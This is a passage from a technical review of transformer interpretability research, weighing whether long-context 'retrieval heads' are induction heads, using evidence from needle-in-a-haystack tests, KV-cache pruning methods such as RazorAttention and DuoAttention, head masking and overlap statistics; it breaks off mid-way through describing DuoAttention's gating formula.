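Strict induction may have no match in the needle for the first word of the answer, but the question usually helps the model by repeating much of the needle's wording. In the common version of the test, which *Nevermind* (2024) uses to study how models follow instructions, the needle opens with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", so the two share eight words in a row.

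If the model begins by restating the question, induction can produce the rest of the answer. Once the model has written "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", the word "eat" is an ordinary induction target, with nine matching words before it in the needle. Only the word "is" is ambiguous for induction, because "San Francisco" has already occurred twice, followed by "is" in the needle and by a question mark in the question. The model's general knowledge of grammar would be enough to choose "is".

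If the model answers "Eat a sandwich" immediately, the current token is the question mark or, in a chat model, a marker that opens the model's turn. Matching either token would not lead the head to the needle. Induction could still work if the head loosely matched several recent tokens instead of requiring an exact match on the last one. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, provides some evidence that the keys allow this. Oskin measured how strongly nearby tokens contribute to a key in an unmodified Mistral-7B. The token itself contributes a vector of length 4.9, and the four tokens before it contribute 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. The key at "eat" would therefore carry traces of "is", "Francisco", "San" and "in". A query at the end of the question that carried similar traces could match it.

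This would be the approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues suggested for large models, although they could not trace its mechanism in models with feed-forward layers. The induction view needs this looser definition to cover the first word, but the definition makes the view harder to refute, since almost any head that finds text by similarity and copies it could count as an induction head.

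Other versions of the test also share words between question and needle, though not always in a way that helps strict induction. Bayram's passphrase needle is "The secret passphrase is CODE", where CODE stands for random characters, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" A model that repeats the needle's opening words can continue the pattern, but Bayram's detector checks attention only where the answer begins. It therefore selects heads that find the start of the needle, while the copying score mostly measures how well heads continue copying. This may be one reason Bayram's two detection methods chose rather different heads, and it remains possible that some heads find a passage and others copy it.

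RULER, a widely used set of long-context tests, goes further and starts the answer for the model. In the templates given in *CriticalKV* (2025), the needle is "One of the special magic numbers for {word} is: {number}". The prompt ends with "The special magic number for {word} mentioned in the provided text is", and the model has to supply the number. Exact induction would not produce it, although the setting looks ideal for induction. The current token is "is", which occurs throughout the document, and in the needle it comes before a colon, so a head that followed the pattern exactly would copy the colon. The useful match is the key word, which comes six words before the final "is" in the prompt.

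The model may make the connection earlier, while it reads the question. Ma and colleagues found that their detected heads look up the question's words in the document. In Llama-3.1-8B, when a question token also occurred in the document, these heads put 8.99% of its attention on the tokens right after the matches, compared with 0.38% for other heads. In Mistral, the figures were 3.78% and 0.19%. Part of the difference comes from how they chose the heads, which was by how much attention the question's tokens gave to the answer in tests where question and answer often share words.

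Oskin reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. When several passages of the same form compete, the model reads the one available while it processes the question's key word. Adding the right passage to the cache later works only if the model processes the question again. Shared words also seem to matter more with distance. A question that only described the needle worked at about a thousand tokens but almost never at 32,000 or more. We would expect this if long-range reading depended on matching words, as induction does.

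### Picking out one match among hundreds

In a document with hundreds of copies of "a", the induction view works only if real heads give more weight to places where a longer stretch of text matches.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a two-layer circuit that does this. In the first layer, k heads each copy a token from a fixed distance back, so that every position carries a record of its last k tokens. One head in the second layer compares the record at the current position with the record just before each candidate token. Its attention weight on a candidate is proportional to

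e^(β|M|)

where |M| is the number of tokens that match and β sets how sharply the head prefers longer matches. Suppose one place in a 50,000-token document matches on five tokens, 500 places match on one, and the rest match on none. The right place then gets half of the attention when β is about 2.2. If the head compared only one token, the right place could never get more than one part in 501.

Oskin looked for this behaviour in Mistral-7B, using 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. The first step was to select 16 "reader heads", the heads whose attention best predicted the model's next token under this rule: find the earlier occurrence of the current token that the heads attend to, and copy what followed it. Thirteen of the 16 were selected on both halves of the novels, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin calls them the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues "seen from the forecasting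 side".

All 13 heads gave more attention to longer matches. In the clearest case, head 0 of layer 18, the token after a one-token match received 20.7 times the head's average attention at that distance, and the token after a two-token match received 176.3 times the average. This 8.5-fold increase corresponds to a β of 2.1, close to what the 50,000-token example requires.

However, the increase stops there. With three or more matching tokens, the figure was 147. Over all heads in the model, it rose from 1.71 to 3.80 and then only to 4.6. If a head preferred the right place to each of 500 one-token matches by a factor of only 8.5, that place would receive less than 2% of the attention. The retrieval detector would still count this as retrieval, because it would be the largest single weight, but the head would add little to the output. Novels may understate the effect, since many repeated three-word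 sequences in prose are stock phrases that do little to predict the next word. Still, the measurements support a preference for two-token matches over one-token matches, but not the exponential growth in the theoretical circuit.

The reader heads also choose well among earlier occurrences without a longer match to follow. Oskin compared them with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching stretch before it. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads were right and the rule was wrong, and in roughly four-fifths of those, the heads' choice shared no preceding token with the current text. In one example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" from a sentence hundreds of tokens earlier about the same people. These cases include only failures of the longest-match rule, so they are weak evidence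 of how often the heads ignore the longest match, but they show that matching recent tokens cannot be the whole mechanism.

There are two problems with treating these 13 heads as Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads. First, Oskin did not compute retrieval scores or mask any heads. The evidence for the link is that Mistral's attention to a distant needle peaks at layer 15, where the reader heads begin. Second, four of the 13 favour the earlier copy of the current token over the token after that copy. Head 21 of layer 15, for example, gives the earlier copy 16.3 times its average attention and the token after it 2.1 times. These four lean towards echo behaviour, which does not count towards a retrieval score.

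### RazorAttention as a practical test

Tang and colleagues wanted to shrink the KV cache by removing distant text from most heads' caches. They needed to exempt any head that uses distant text, which they called a "retrieval head". To find these heads, they fed each model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. They then kept the full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores.

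The other 85% of heads keep the first four tokens of the input and either the last 4,000 tokens or the last fifth of the input, whichever is longer. RazorAttention replaces the rest with a single "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the discarded keys and values. The softmax counts this token once for each discarded token. For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, the cache shrinks to about 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of its original size.

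In the needle test on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, the result depends on the number of protected heads. Every row except the last includes the 1% of echo heads.

| Induction heads with full cache | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.54 |
| 8% | 78.40 |
| 11% | 84.55 |
| 14% | 86.59 |
| all heads | 87.05 |

With 14%, the model loses less than half a point. This is striking because the ranking is based on random tokens, which don't test whether a head can understand a question or recognise a relevant passage. Even so, the distant cache of the selected heads is nearly enough for a real retrieval task.

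A comparison with random heads strengthens the case. On English questions about documents, the model scored 46.94% with the full cache and 40.81% when every head kept only the last 4,000 tokens. Exempting the selected heads from this limit raised the score to 45.48%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Exempting random heads gave 40.7%, which was no improvement.

The echo heads fit the induction view less well. Tang and colleagues report that adding just 1% of them greatly improved the needle results of Llama-2-7B-80K, which implies that long-range retrieval needs more than induction heads alone. They suggest that induction heads depend on echo heads and cite Olsson and colleagues for the idea, but in the standard circuit induction heads depend on previous-token heads. An echo head also can't fetch the answer from "Francisco" in the needle, because the model processes that word before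 it reaches "eat a sandwich", so the vector there contains nothing about the later words. An echo head could fetch what came before "Francisco" and help a later head confirm that it has the right passage.

### How well the induction ranking finds retrieval heads

RazorAttention's results suggest that many retrieval heads rank well below the strongest induction heads. Wu and colleagues counted about 5% of heads as retrieval heads, so if these were simply the strongest induction heads, protecting the top 5% should have been almost enough. But with 5% of induction heads and 1% of echo heads protected, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat was still 17.5 points below its full score. RazorAttention had to protect about three times as many heads.

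The score, though low, may still overstate how good the ranking is. RazorAttention cuts nothing from inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens every head can still attend to the last 40% of the text, and at 20,000 or more, the last 20%. Every head can therefore attend to some of the needles, whether or not the method protects it. Tang and colleagues do not report the needle score with no heads protected, so it is unclear how much of the 69.54 comes from the selected 6%.

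The large set has other possible explanations that do not count against the induction view. Many heads below the 0.1 threshold still copy a needle token occasionally, and cutting all their caches at once may do damage. To show that the ranking is at fault, one would have to protect the top 5% of heads by retrieval score in the same model and find that they do better. The probe's block length could also matter, because a head that matches well over 2,500 tokens but poorly over 30,000 would take a place in the top 14% without helping on long inputs.

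In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the RazorAttention ranking on four Qwen3 models. They limited the lower-ranked heads to a window of 1,024 tokens, with no compensation token, and averaged the results of six needle tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They also ran a search that chose heads directly by their effect on needle scores.

| Model | All heads full | Top 50% full | Top 25% full | Top 12.5% full | 12.5% full, chosen by search |
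|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.7 | 64.8 | 47.8 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 33.9 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 78.4 | 37.2 | 11.6 | 26.9 |

These scores are far below those of Tang and colleagues, although 12.5% is nearly the same share of heads. The harsher cut probably explains much of the difference, because the search also did badly. If 12.5% of heads is too few when they are chosen by needle score, the size of the set that RazorAttention needed is weak evidence against its ranking.

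The comparison provides some support for the induction view. Ghaddar and colleagues tested five other fixed rankings, all computed on needle-style examples. With 12.5% of heads left at full range, the ranking from random tokens beat all five in every model, though every ranking did poorly in the 30B model. However, none of the five used the retrieval score. The formula for the induction target in their paper also mistakenly points to the token before the earlier copy instead of the one after it. If their program contained the same error, the random-token ranking succeeded mainly because of the echo score.

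Cutting a head's distant cache is a milder intervention than masking the head, because the head can still attend to the question and recent text and contribute to the output. The RazorAttention results therefore show that the selected heads' attention to distant text is nearly sufficient for the needle test when the other heads can still do this. They do not show that each selected head is necessary, or that it copies the needle. Many of the 14% could be induction heads that play no part in retrieval.

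A random-token probe may also miss heads that retrieve by other means. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words and their meaning. Copying nonsense depends on token induction heads, so a probe that repeats random tokens mainly finds those. Disabling them made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues masked enough retrieval heads, their models lost the facts themselves. The two experiments used different tasks, but the contrast in their results is hard to explain if retrieval heads are only token induction heads.

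The cache experiments better fit a weaker version of the induction view, in which most retrieval heads have fairly high induction scores but many heads with high induction scores do not retrieve. In that case, a long enough list of the heads with the highest induction scores would include most of the retrieval heads. Ma and colleagues measured a positive correlation between induction scores and their own detection scores, which also fits this version.

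## The case that retrieval heads are a different kind of head

On the opposing view, retrieval heads and induction heads both copy, but they select what to copy in different ways. Wu and colleagues describe the two as closely connected but deny that their work is a "rediscovery" of induction heads. Bayram calls them "related but distinct" and says the two sets need not contain the same heads. Both papers list several differences, only some of which concern how the heads work.

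### Differences of mechanism and differences of setting

Wu and colleagues first point to scale, saying that Olsson and colleagues focused on transformers with fewer than a billion parameters, while they studied models with 7 to 34 billion. This difference comes from the researchers' choice of models. Large models also have induction heads, with scores of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B.

Another argument for the distinction is that the two kinds of head were studied with different tasks. Olsson and colleagues studied how models learn from their context, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly asked questions without giving any worked examples. But one head could do the same job in both settings. For example, it could copy "sandwich" when a sentence repeats and also copy it into an answer.

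A further difference does concern mechanism, though its wording changed between versions of the paper. In the April 2024 preprint, retrieval heads redirect information according to the context but are not responsible for "inferring programs". In the 2025 version, they redirect information "without directly executing inference programs". Inferring a program presumably means working out a rule from examples, such as "give the opposite of each word". A strict induction head doesn't do that either, since it only finds a match and copies the next token. The difference therefore separates retrieval heads from function-vector heads, which carry a description of the task, better than it separates them from induction heads.

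Bayram distinguishes the two kinds of head by what they match. An induction head "keys on local token-level repetition", while a retrieval head copies a distant passage because it is needed to answer a question.

| Stated difference | Source | What kind of difference it is |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models | Wu and colleagues | Setting |
| Learning from context or answering direct questions | Wu and colleagues | Setting |
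| Redirecting information or inferring a program | Wu and colleagues | Mechanism, but strict induction heads infer no program |
| Distance to the copied text | Bayram | Setting, unless the matching itself changes with distance |
| Matching repeated tokens or matching what the question asks for | Bayram | Mechanism |
| Definition by attention to a known target or by completing a pattern | Bayram | Measurement |

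The most important difference is where the head's query comes from. An induction head's query comes from the current token and perhaps a few tokens before it, whereas a retrieval head's query, as Bayram describes it, must also carry information from the question.

Suppose a document contains "The code for the red door is 4719" and "The code for the blue door is 8052". The user asks for the blue door's code, and the answer begins "The code is". Matching only these last three words gives a head no basis for choosing between the numbers. A head whose query also carries "blue" from the question can attend to 8052. Changing only the colour in the question would distinguish the two kinds of head.

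### Why one matching token is not enough

The strongest mechanical argument for a separate kind of head is that matching one common word cannot single out the needle. Suppose the model has written "eat a sandwich in" and must now write "Dolores", and "in" occurs a thousand times in a 50,000-token document. If "the" follows 250 of those occurrences and "Dolores" follows only one, a head that matches only "in" gives "the" 250 times as much weight as "Dolores".

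Defenders of the induction view can reply with the circuit from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, in which each additional matching token multiplies the attention by e^β. The right copy of "in" also matches on "sandwich", "a" and "eat". If the other copies match on nothing further, "Dolores" outvotes "the" when

e^(3β) > 250, or β > 1.84

If only one additional token counted, β would have to exceed 5.5. The reply therefore depends on attention continuing to grow as the match gets longer. This circuit compares each position separately, so the matching tokens don't have to be adjacent. Changing one word in the middle of a quotation would remove only that word's contribution. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences, in which each token depended on a fixed number of earlier ones, learned the attention patterns that the theory predicts.

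Transformers can learn fairly long matches when their task requires them. *Repeat After Me* (2024) describes a transformer trained to copy strings of random tokens and tested on strings in which one short sequence occurred twice, usually followed by a different token each time. The model performed about as well as a program that looks up the last five tokens. However, it was trained only to copy, and its position encoding was not rotary, so the result doesn't show that language models do the same.

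Oskin measured attention across 192 million query-key pairs in novels. Of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, 107 gave at least three times their average attention to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. For 101 of these heads, attention rose by a further factor of at least 1.5 when more than one token matched. Some heads that attend to the earlier copy itself are also sensitive to longer matches. In head 21 of layer 15, attention to that copy rises about sixfold when the token before it matches too. Sensitivity to match length is therefore common and not specific to induction.

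In all 13 reader heads, attention levels off after two matching tokens. The second matching token multiplied it by 2.2 to 8.5, but longer matches changed it by a factor of only 0.8 to 1.3, far short of the 250 needed in the example above.

In one of Oskin's 2,048-token excerpts, "in" would occur about 40 times at the same rate, and "the" would follow about ten of those, so a factor of 8.5 would almost be enough. At 50,000 tokens there are about 25 times as many competitors, but the matching rule doesn't strengthen the head's preference to compensate. However, the heads may discriminate more sharply while the model is quoting, several heads could combine their preferences, and later layers could suppress "the".

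Oskin's results also indicate how much the choice depends on recent text. Each rule in the next table picks an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next. The gain is how much more often the rule agrees with the model's top prediction than a forecaster based on word patterns alone does. The two figures come from selecting the heads on one half of the novels and testing them on the other, then swapping the halves.

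| How the rule picks the earlier occurrence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Best of four rules that use only the text | up to 0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |

The four text-only rules, which included the longest exact match and a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens, recovered 53% to 60% of the gain from the heads' attention. The rest probably comes from context that earlier layers have added to the token vectors, such as which scene or person a sentence is about. This is evidence for a richer kind of matching than strict induction, but it does not establish a separate kind of head, because every rule in the comparison still starts from an earlier copy of the current token.

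### From the question to the passage

Oskin provides better evidence for Bayram's account, finding that when similar passages compete, the right one must be available while the model reads the question's key word. With three competing codes in the document, Mistral-7B gave the right code in 75 of 81 trials when the passage became visible one position before the key word, and in none of 81 when it became visible one position after. In a smaller experiment, the model failed all eight trials when the passage was removed just before the model wrote the digits.

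A strict induction head needs the passage only while the model is writing the answer. Here the model also needed it while reading the question, which suggests that finding a passage and copying it are separate steps, and different heads could carry them out. However, the first step may be matching the key word to its earlier copy, which is the token-level repetition that Bayram assigns to induction heads.

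Oskin's figures for questions that describe an item without naming it, such as "the pet" for "the cat", are also relevant to Bayram's account. The competing codes were again present for these questions.

| Model and long distance | Key word, long distance | Description, long distance | Description, 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 89% | 7% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 9% | 89% |
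| Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 0% | 99% |

The models can match by meaning at short range, but even the largest needed a shared word at long range. Mistral-7B's successes at 32,000 tokens rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 when it first wrote down the name of the thing described. Bayram's phrase "semantically required" therefore describes what the question asks for better than how these models find it at long range.

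### Copying heads as a family

An intermediate view is that strict induction heads and retrieval heads are both kinds of copying head. Their OV circuits both raise the probability of the tokens they attend to, but their QK circuits use different information to find those tokens. On this view, strict induction heads match the preceding token, while retrieval heads match the question or a wider stretch of context.

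Feucht and colleagues' token and concept induction heads are a well-tested example of such a division. To find these heads, the researchers gave a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", and then repeated the sequence. They recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a run in which they had replaced the first copy with other tokens. A concept head raises the probability of the word's second token, "ax", which suggests that the head carries the whole word. A token head raises the probability of the next token when the repeated text is random.

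The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. "Windowpane", for example, splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Before the model copies this word, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where the model is more likely to have assembled the word's meaning. The two copying scores were uncorrelated across heads in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

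This difference could explain why some heads score high on the retrieval test and low on the induction test. Random tokens form no words, so concept heads have little to match in the induction test. A needle in ordinary English consists mostly of short, common words, which are usually single tokens. A single-token word starts and ends at the same position, so a concept head that attends there would score on the retrieval test. Feucht and colleagues did not compute retrieval scores, so this remains a prediction from the definitions.

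Some heads copy both tokens and whole words. In Llama-2-7B, head 2 of layer 11 ranks third for token copying but also attends strongly to the ends of words. The head at the same position in Llama-2-7B-80K ranks seventh on Wu and colleagues' list of retrieval heads, assuming both studies count from zero. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a whole word.

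They then tested what each kind of head contributes by replacing the heads' outputs with average values while models copied or transformed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, and removing concept heads made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Neither change had much effect on copying English words, because either kind of head is enough for that task. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B but less clear for token heads in Pythia-6.9B. A model may likewise pass a needle test in English after losing one kind of head, so masking only the token induction heads cannot settle whether retrieval uses induction in a broader sense.

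"Copying heads" are less alike than the phrase suggests, because concept heads output a representation of a word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

Function-vector heads carry information about the task, so they are not copying heads. Inserting their outputs in a similar experiment changed the language of the answer but kept the word. Their relationship to induction heads is still a useful precedent. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they averaged its output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task.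 They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

In seven models, the top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The zeros are less striking because four of the twelve models have at most 144 heads, so each of their top lists contains at most three. A single shared head would have meant an overlap of at least 33%, which is above the reported range, so all four must be among the seven with no overlap.

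The scores are still related. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A typical top function-vector head would therefore fall outside the top 2% of induction heads but inside the top 14%, the share that RazorAttention protected. Retrieval heads could be related to induction heads in the same way, which would explain why a long list of induction heads was enough for the needle test when a short one was not.

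This correlation can also make masking experiments misleading. Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks. In models above a billion parameters, when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing the other induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. A needle test with induction heads masked needs the same control, sparing the top retrieval heads, because some induction heads may also be retrieval heads.

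In seven Pythia models, many function-vector heads also had high induction scores earlier in training, which later fell. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. No function-vector heads were observed becoming induction heads.

They offer two explanations. Some heads may start as induction heads and later stop doing induction, or the heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with their masking results, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance.

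### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about overlap, function and time of formation.

| | Same kind of head | Different kinds | Family of copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The top retrieval heads are also top induction heads, if the induction test covers long distances | Little more than chance | Scores correlate, but the top lists differ |
| Function | Masking the top induction heads stops needle retrieval | Each set can fail without affecting the other's task | The damage depends on whether the task needs exact tokens, meanings or a match to the question |
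| Formation | Both abilities appear together in the same heads | The two sets form independently | Induction comes first, and some induction heads later become retrieval heads |

If a model with 1,024 heads has 40 retrieval heads and 40 induction heads, the two sets would share only 40 × 40 / 1,024 ≈ 1.6 heads on average by chance. A somewhat larger overlap would still be compatible with their being separate kinds if both were concentrated in the same layers. Bayram's statement that the sets "need not coincide" allows almost any overlap, so it is weaker than the claim in the middle column.

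The clearest evidence that retrieval heads and induction heads have different functions would come from two masking experiments. Masking retrieval heads with low induction scores would have to stop needle retrieval but leave the model able to repeat random tokens, and masking induction heads with low retrieval scores would have to do the opposite.

If retrieval heads and induction heads formed at different times in training, that would count against the view that they are the same heads, but it would fit both of the other views. To distinguish between those two, researchers would have to track individual heads through training and check whether the ones that end up retrieving began as induction heads.

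## Do the same heads score high on both tests?

If retrieval heads are induction heads working at long range, the heads with the highest retrieval scores should also have some of the highest induction scores. Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison while developing HeadMem, a system that uses a model's retrieval heads to search documents the model has already processed. They scored every head in three models on both retrieval and induction, and the results differ between models.

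### Induction scores of the HeadMem heads

To find retrieval heads, Ma and colleagues used 80 questions about documents of 16,000 tokens. They measured how much attention each question token gave to the answer in the document, averaged this for each head, and kept the 16 heads with the highest averages. For the induction test, they showed the model 200 random tokens twice and averaged the results over eight such sequences.

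In Llama-3.1-8B, the 16 retrieval heads had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other 1,008 heads. The rank correlation between retrieval and induction scores across all heads was 0.70 (1 means both scores put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated). In Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.45.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the 16 retrieval heads averaged only 0.009 on induction, less than the 0.039 of the other heads. Their echo score was higher, at 0.153 against 0.018 for the other heads. If they behaved the same way while the model wrote its answer, Wu and colleagues' detector would miss them.

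Even the Llama result doesn't show that the two sets are the same. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads (roughly 31) scored 0.3 or more on a similar induction test. If Llama-3.1-8B is comparable, its 16 strongest induction heads would all score 0.3 or more. HeadMem's 16 heads average 0.195, so they could not all be among them. That average could come from a few strong induction heads and a dozen weak ones.

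The two highest-ranked heads, both in layer 2, show some evidence of real induction. Ma and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into many simpler features, to find which features made these heads attend to the token after a match. On the question side, the leading feature mostly represented the current word in 64% of questions for one head and 54% for the other. On the document side, the leading feature was typically about 14 times as common right after that word as elsewhere, which is how a mark left by a previous-token head would look. But the five largest pairs of features accounted for less than a tenth of the total effect, so this is only part of how the heads find a match.

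The main caveat is that Ma and colleagues did not select these heads by Wu and colleagues' copying score. They also ran the model on each question without the document, then compared the resulting queries with keys stored earlier. Normally, a head in a middle layer can form its query from a vector that already contains information from the document. Leaving that information out favoured heads that need only the words of the question, which probably explains why the top two are in layer 2, earlier than any of Wu and colleagues' ten strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K. A detector that favours word matching will also tend to select induction heads, so the correlation of 0.70 may overstate the link for retrieval heads in general.

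The comparison doesn't test long-range matching either. The random-token test had a gap of only 199 tokens, and the detector used queries and keys from before the rotary step, so distance had no effect on its scores.

### Masking the HeadMem heads

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the models use these heads when they read a document normally. They masked the heads throughout the run and tested the models on 20 contexts of 32,000 tokens, with eight questions each. For comparison, they masked random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, a stricter control that Wu and colleagues' experiment lacked.

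| Model | Heads masked | Score with no masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked, median | Random heads masked, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 52.6 to 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 to 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 52.8 to 71.2 |

Both models therefore depend on their retrieval heads, which look like induction heads in Llama but like echo heads in Qwen2.5. So a head can be useful for retrieval without being an induction head.

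In Llama, however, three of the 23 random sets of 16 heads lowered the score at least as much as the retrieval heads did when masked. Ma and colleagues traced this to heads 9 and 11 in layer 8, which the detector had missed even though they were among the most important for the task. Masking head 9 alone lowered the score to 65.5, and masking head 11 alone lowered it to 72.2. Masking any one of six other heads from the random sets lowered it by no more than 0.8 points.

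### Why correlated scores can have different top heads

A rank correlation over 1,024 heads mostly describes the heads that nobody would call retrieval or induction heads. Suppose 379 heads sometimes attend to distant text and 645 never do. The first group scores higher than the second on both tests, but within each group the two scores are unrelated. If p is the share of heads in the first group, the rank correlation over all heads is

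3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.70

This equals the correlation Ma and colleagues found in Llama, yet the two top-16 lists would share only 16 × 16 / 379 ≈ 0.7 heads on average. If the two scores instead followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlation, the lists would share about five. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore compatible with anything from almost no overlap among the top heads to a good deal of it. Ma and colleagues do not report the overlap.

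In the Qwen2.5 results, induction and retrieval scores correlated at 0.28 across all 784 heads, but the top 16 retrieval heads scored below average on induction.

A rank correlation can also mean little when many heads have tied scores. In Bayram's comparison of two retrieval detectors, 86% of Qwen2.5's heads scored exactly zero. Yin and Steinhardt avoided basing their main analysis of induction and function-vector heads on a rank correlation because so many heads score low on both measures.

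*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) gives direct counts of the overlap for a related task, in which small models copy a number from their written working into the final answer. The top 20 heads for this task and the top 20 induction heads had seven heads in common in a Gemma model, five in a Llama model and two in a Qwen model. The first two overlaps are well above chance. The Qwen model has 336 heads, so we would expect about 1.2 shared heads by chance (20 × 20 / 336), and two is not clearly more than that. The Llama model had five shared heads even though the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.25.

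Copying a number over a short distance differs from retrieving a sentence from a long document, but these counts fit the view that the two kinds of head are related, even though the top-scoring heads are partly different. As in Ma and colleagues' results, the relationship is weakest in a Qwen model.

### Different detectors choose different heads

The number of retrieval heads that are also induction heads depends on how retrieval heads are defined. Researchers use at least six detectors, which differ in what a head must do to qualify and in the text used to test it.

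| Source | What makes a head score high | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | It attends most to the needle token being copied | 3% to 6% |
| Bayram | It attends most to the needle when the answer begins | 4% to 9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Question tokens attend to the answer, with the question read alone | 16 heads |
| Query-focused heads | Question tokens attend to the relevant passage | 16 heads in models under 10 billion parameters |
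| Contrastive heads | Question tokens attend to the relevant passage more than to similar wrong ones | 8 heads |
| DuoAttention | The model's output changes when the head can't attend to distant text | 25% or 50% of key-value heads |

The contrastive detector comes from Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. They gave models a question and 50 passages, one of which contained the answer. The other 49 were "hard negatives", passages that a search system had ranked as similar to the question. For each head h, they calculated

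score(h) = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t)]

where s⁺ is the attention that the question gives to the right passage, the sum runs over the attention s⁻ given to each wrong passage, and t sets how sharply the score separates them. A head that attends strongly to every passage about the right topic can rank high among query-focused heads, but it scores low here.

Tran and colleagues compared their list for Llama-3.1-8B with needle-test heads and query-focused heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* also compares query-focused heads with needle-test heads. The next table combines the two comparisons. The top-8 figure in its third row was counted from the lists that Tran and colleagues printed.

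| Lists compared in Llama-3.1-8B | Shared in top 8 | Shared in top 32 | Shared in top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and needle-test | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Contrastive and query-focused | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| Query-focused and needle-test | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Expected by chance | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

The contrastive and needle-test lists share none of their top eight heads but half of their top 32. The detectors pick out largely the same heads as taking part in retrieval, but rank their importance differently. A study that takes only the top eight or 16 heads could therefore find many induction heads with one detector and few with another.

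The choice of detection text also matters. In Tran and colleagues' data, the top 32 contrastive heads include 27 query-focused heads and 16 needle-test heads, so at least 11 heads (27 + 16 − 32) are on all three lists. The original query-focused study found only eight heads shared between its top 32 and the needle-test heads in the same model. One likely reason is that it used questions about long chat histories, while Tran and colleagues used search questions for both of their detectors.

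Head 11 of layer 8, one of the two heads that HeadMem's detector missed, is in the contrastive top eight, assuming both studies number heads the same way. The eight strongest needle-test heads in the same model range from layer 5 to layer 27, so none are in layer 2, where HeadMem found its top two.

Bayram's two detectors pick partly different heads, even though both use the same needle test. Their lists have a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5. When two lists are the same length, a Jaccard similarity of J means that each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its heads with the other, so the lists share 64% of their heads in OLMo-2 and 36% in Qwen2.5.

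Masking can show which of these lists contains the heads a model relies on more. The query-focused study masked the top 32 heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the needle-test heads lowered its performance much less. So the detector that does not measure copying found heads that were more important for a copying task. This would make sense if other heads can take over copying more easily than finding the passage, perhaps because many heads can copy once the model has found the right place.

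DuoAttention avoids judging heads by their attention patterns. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when it can attend only to the first tokens and the most recent ones. To find such heads, they give each head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mix two versions of its output:

output = α × (output with full attention) + (1 − α) × (output with restricted attention)

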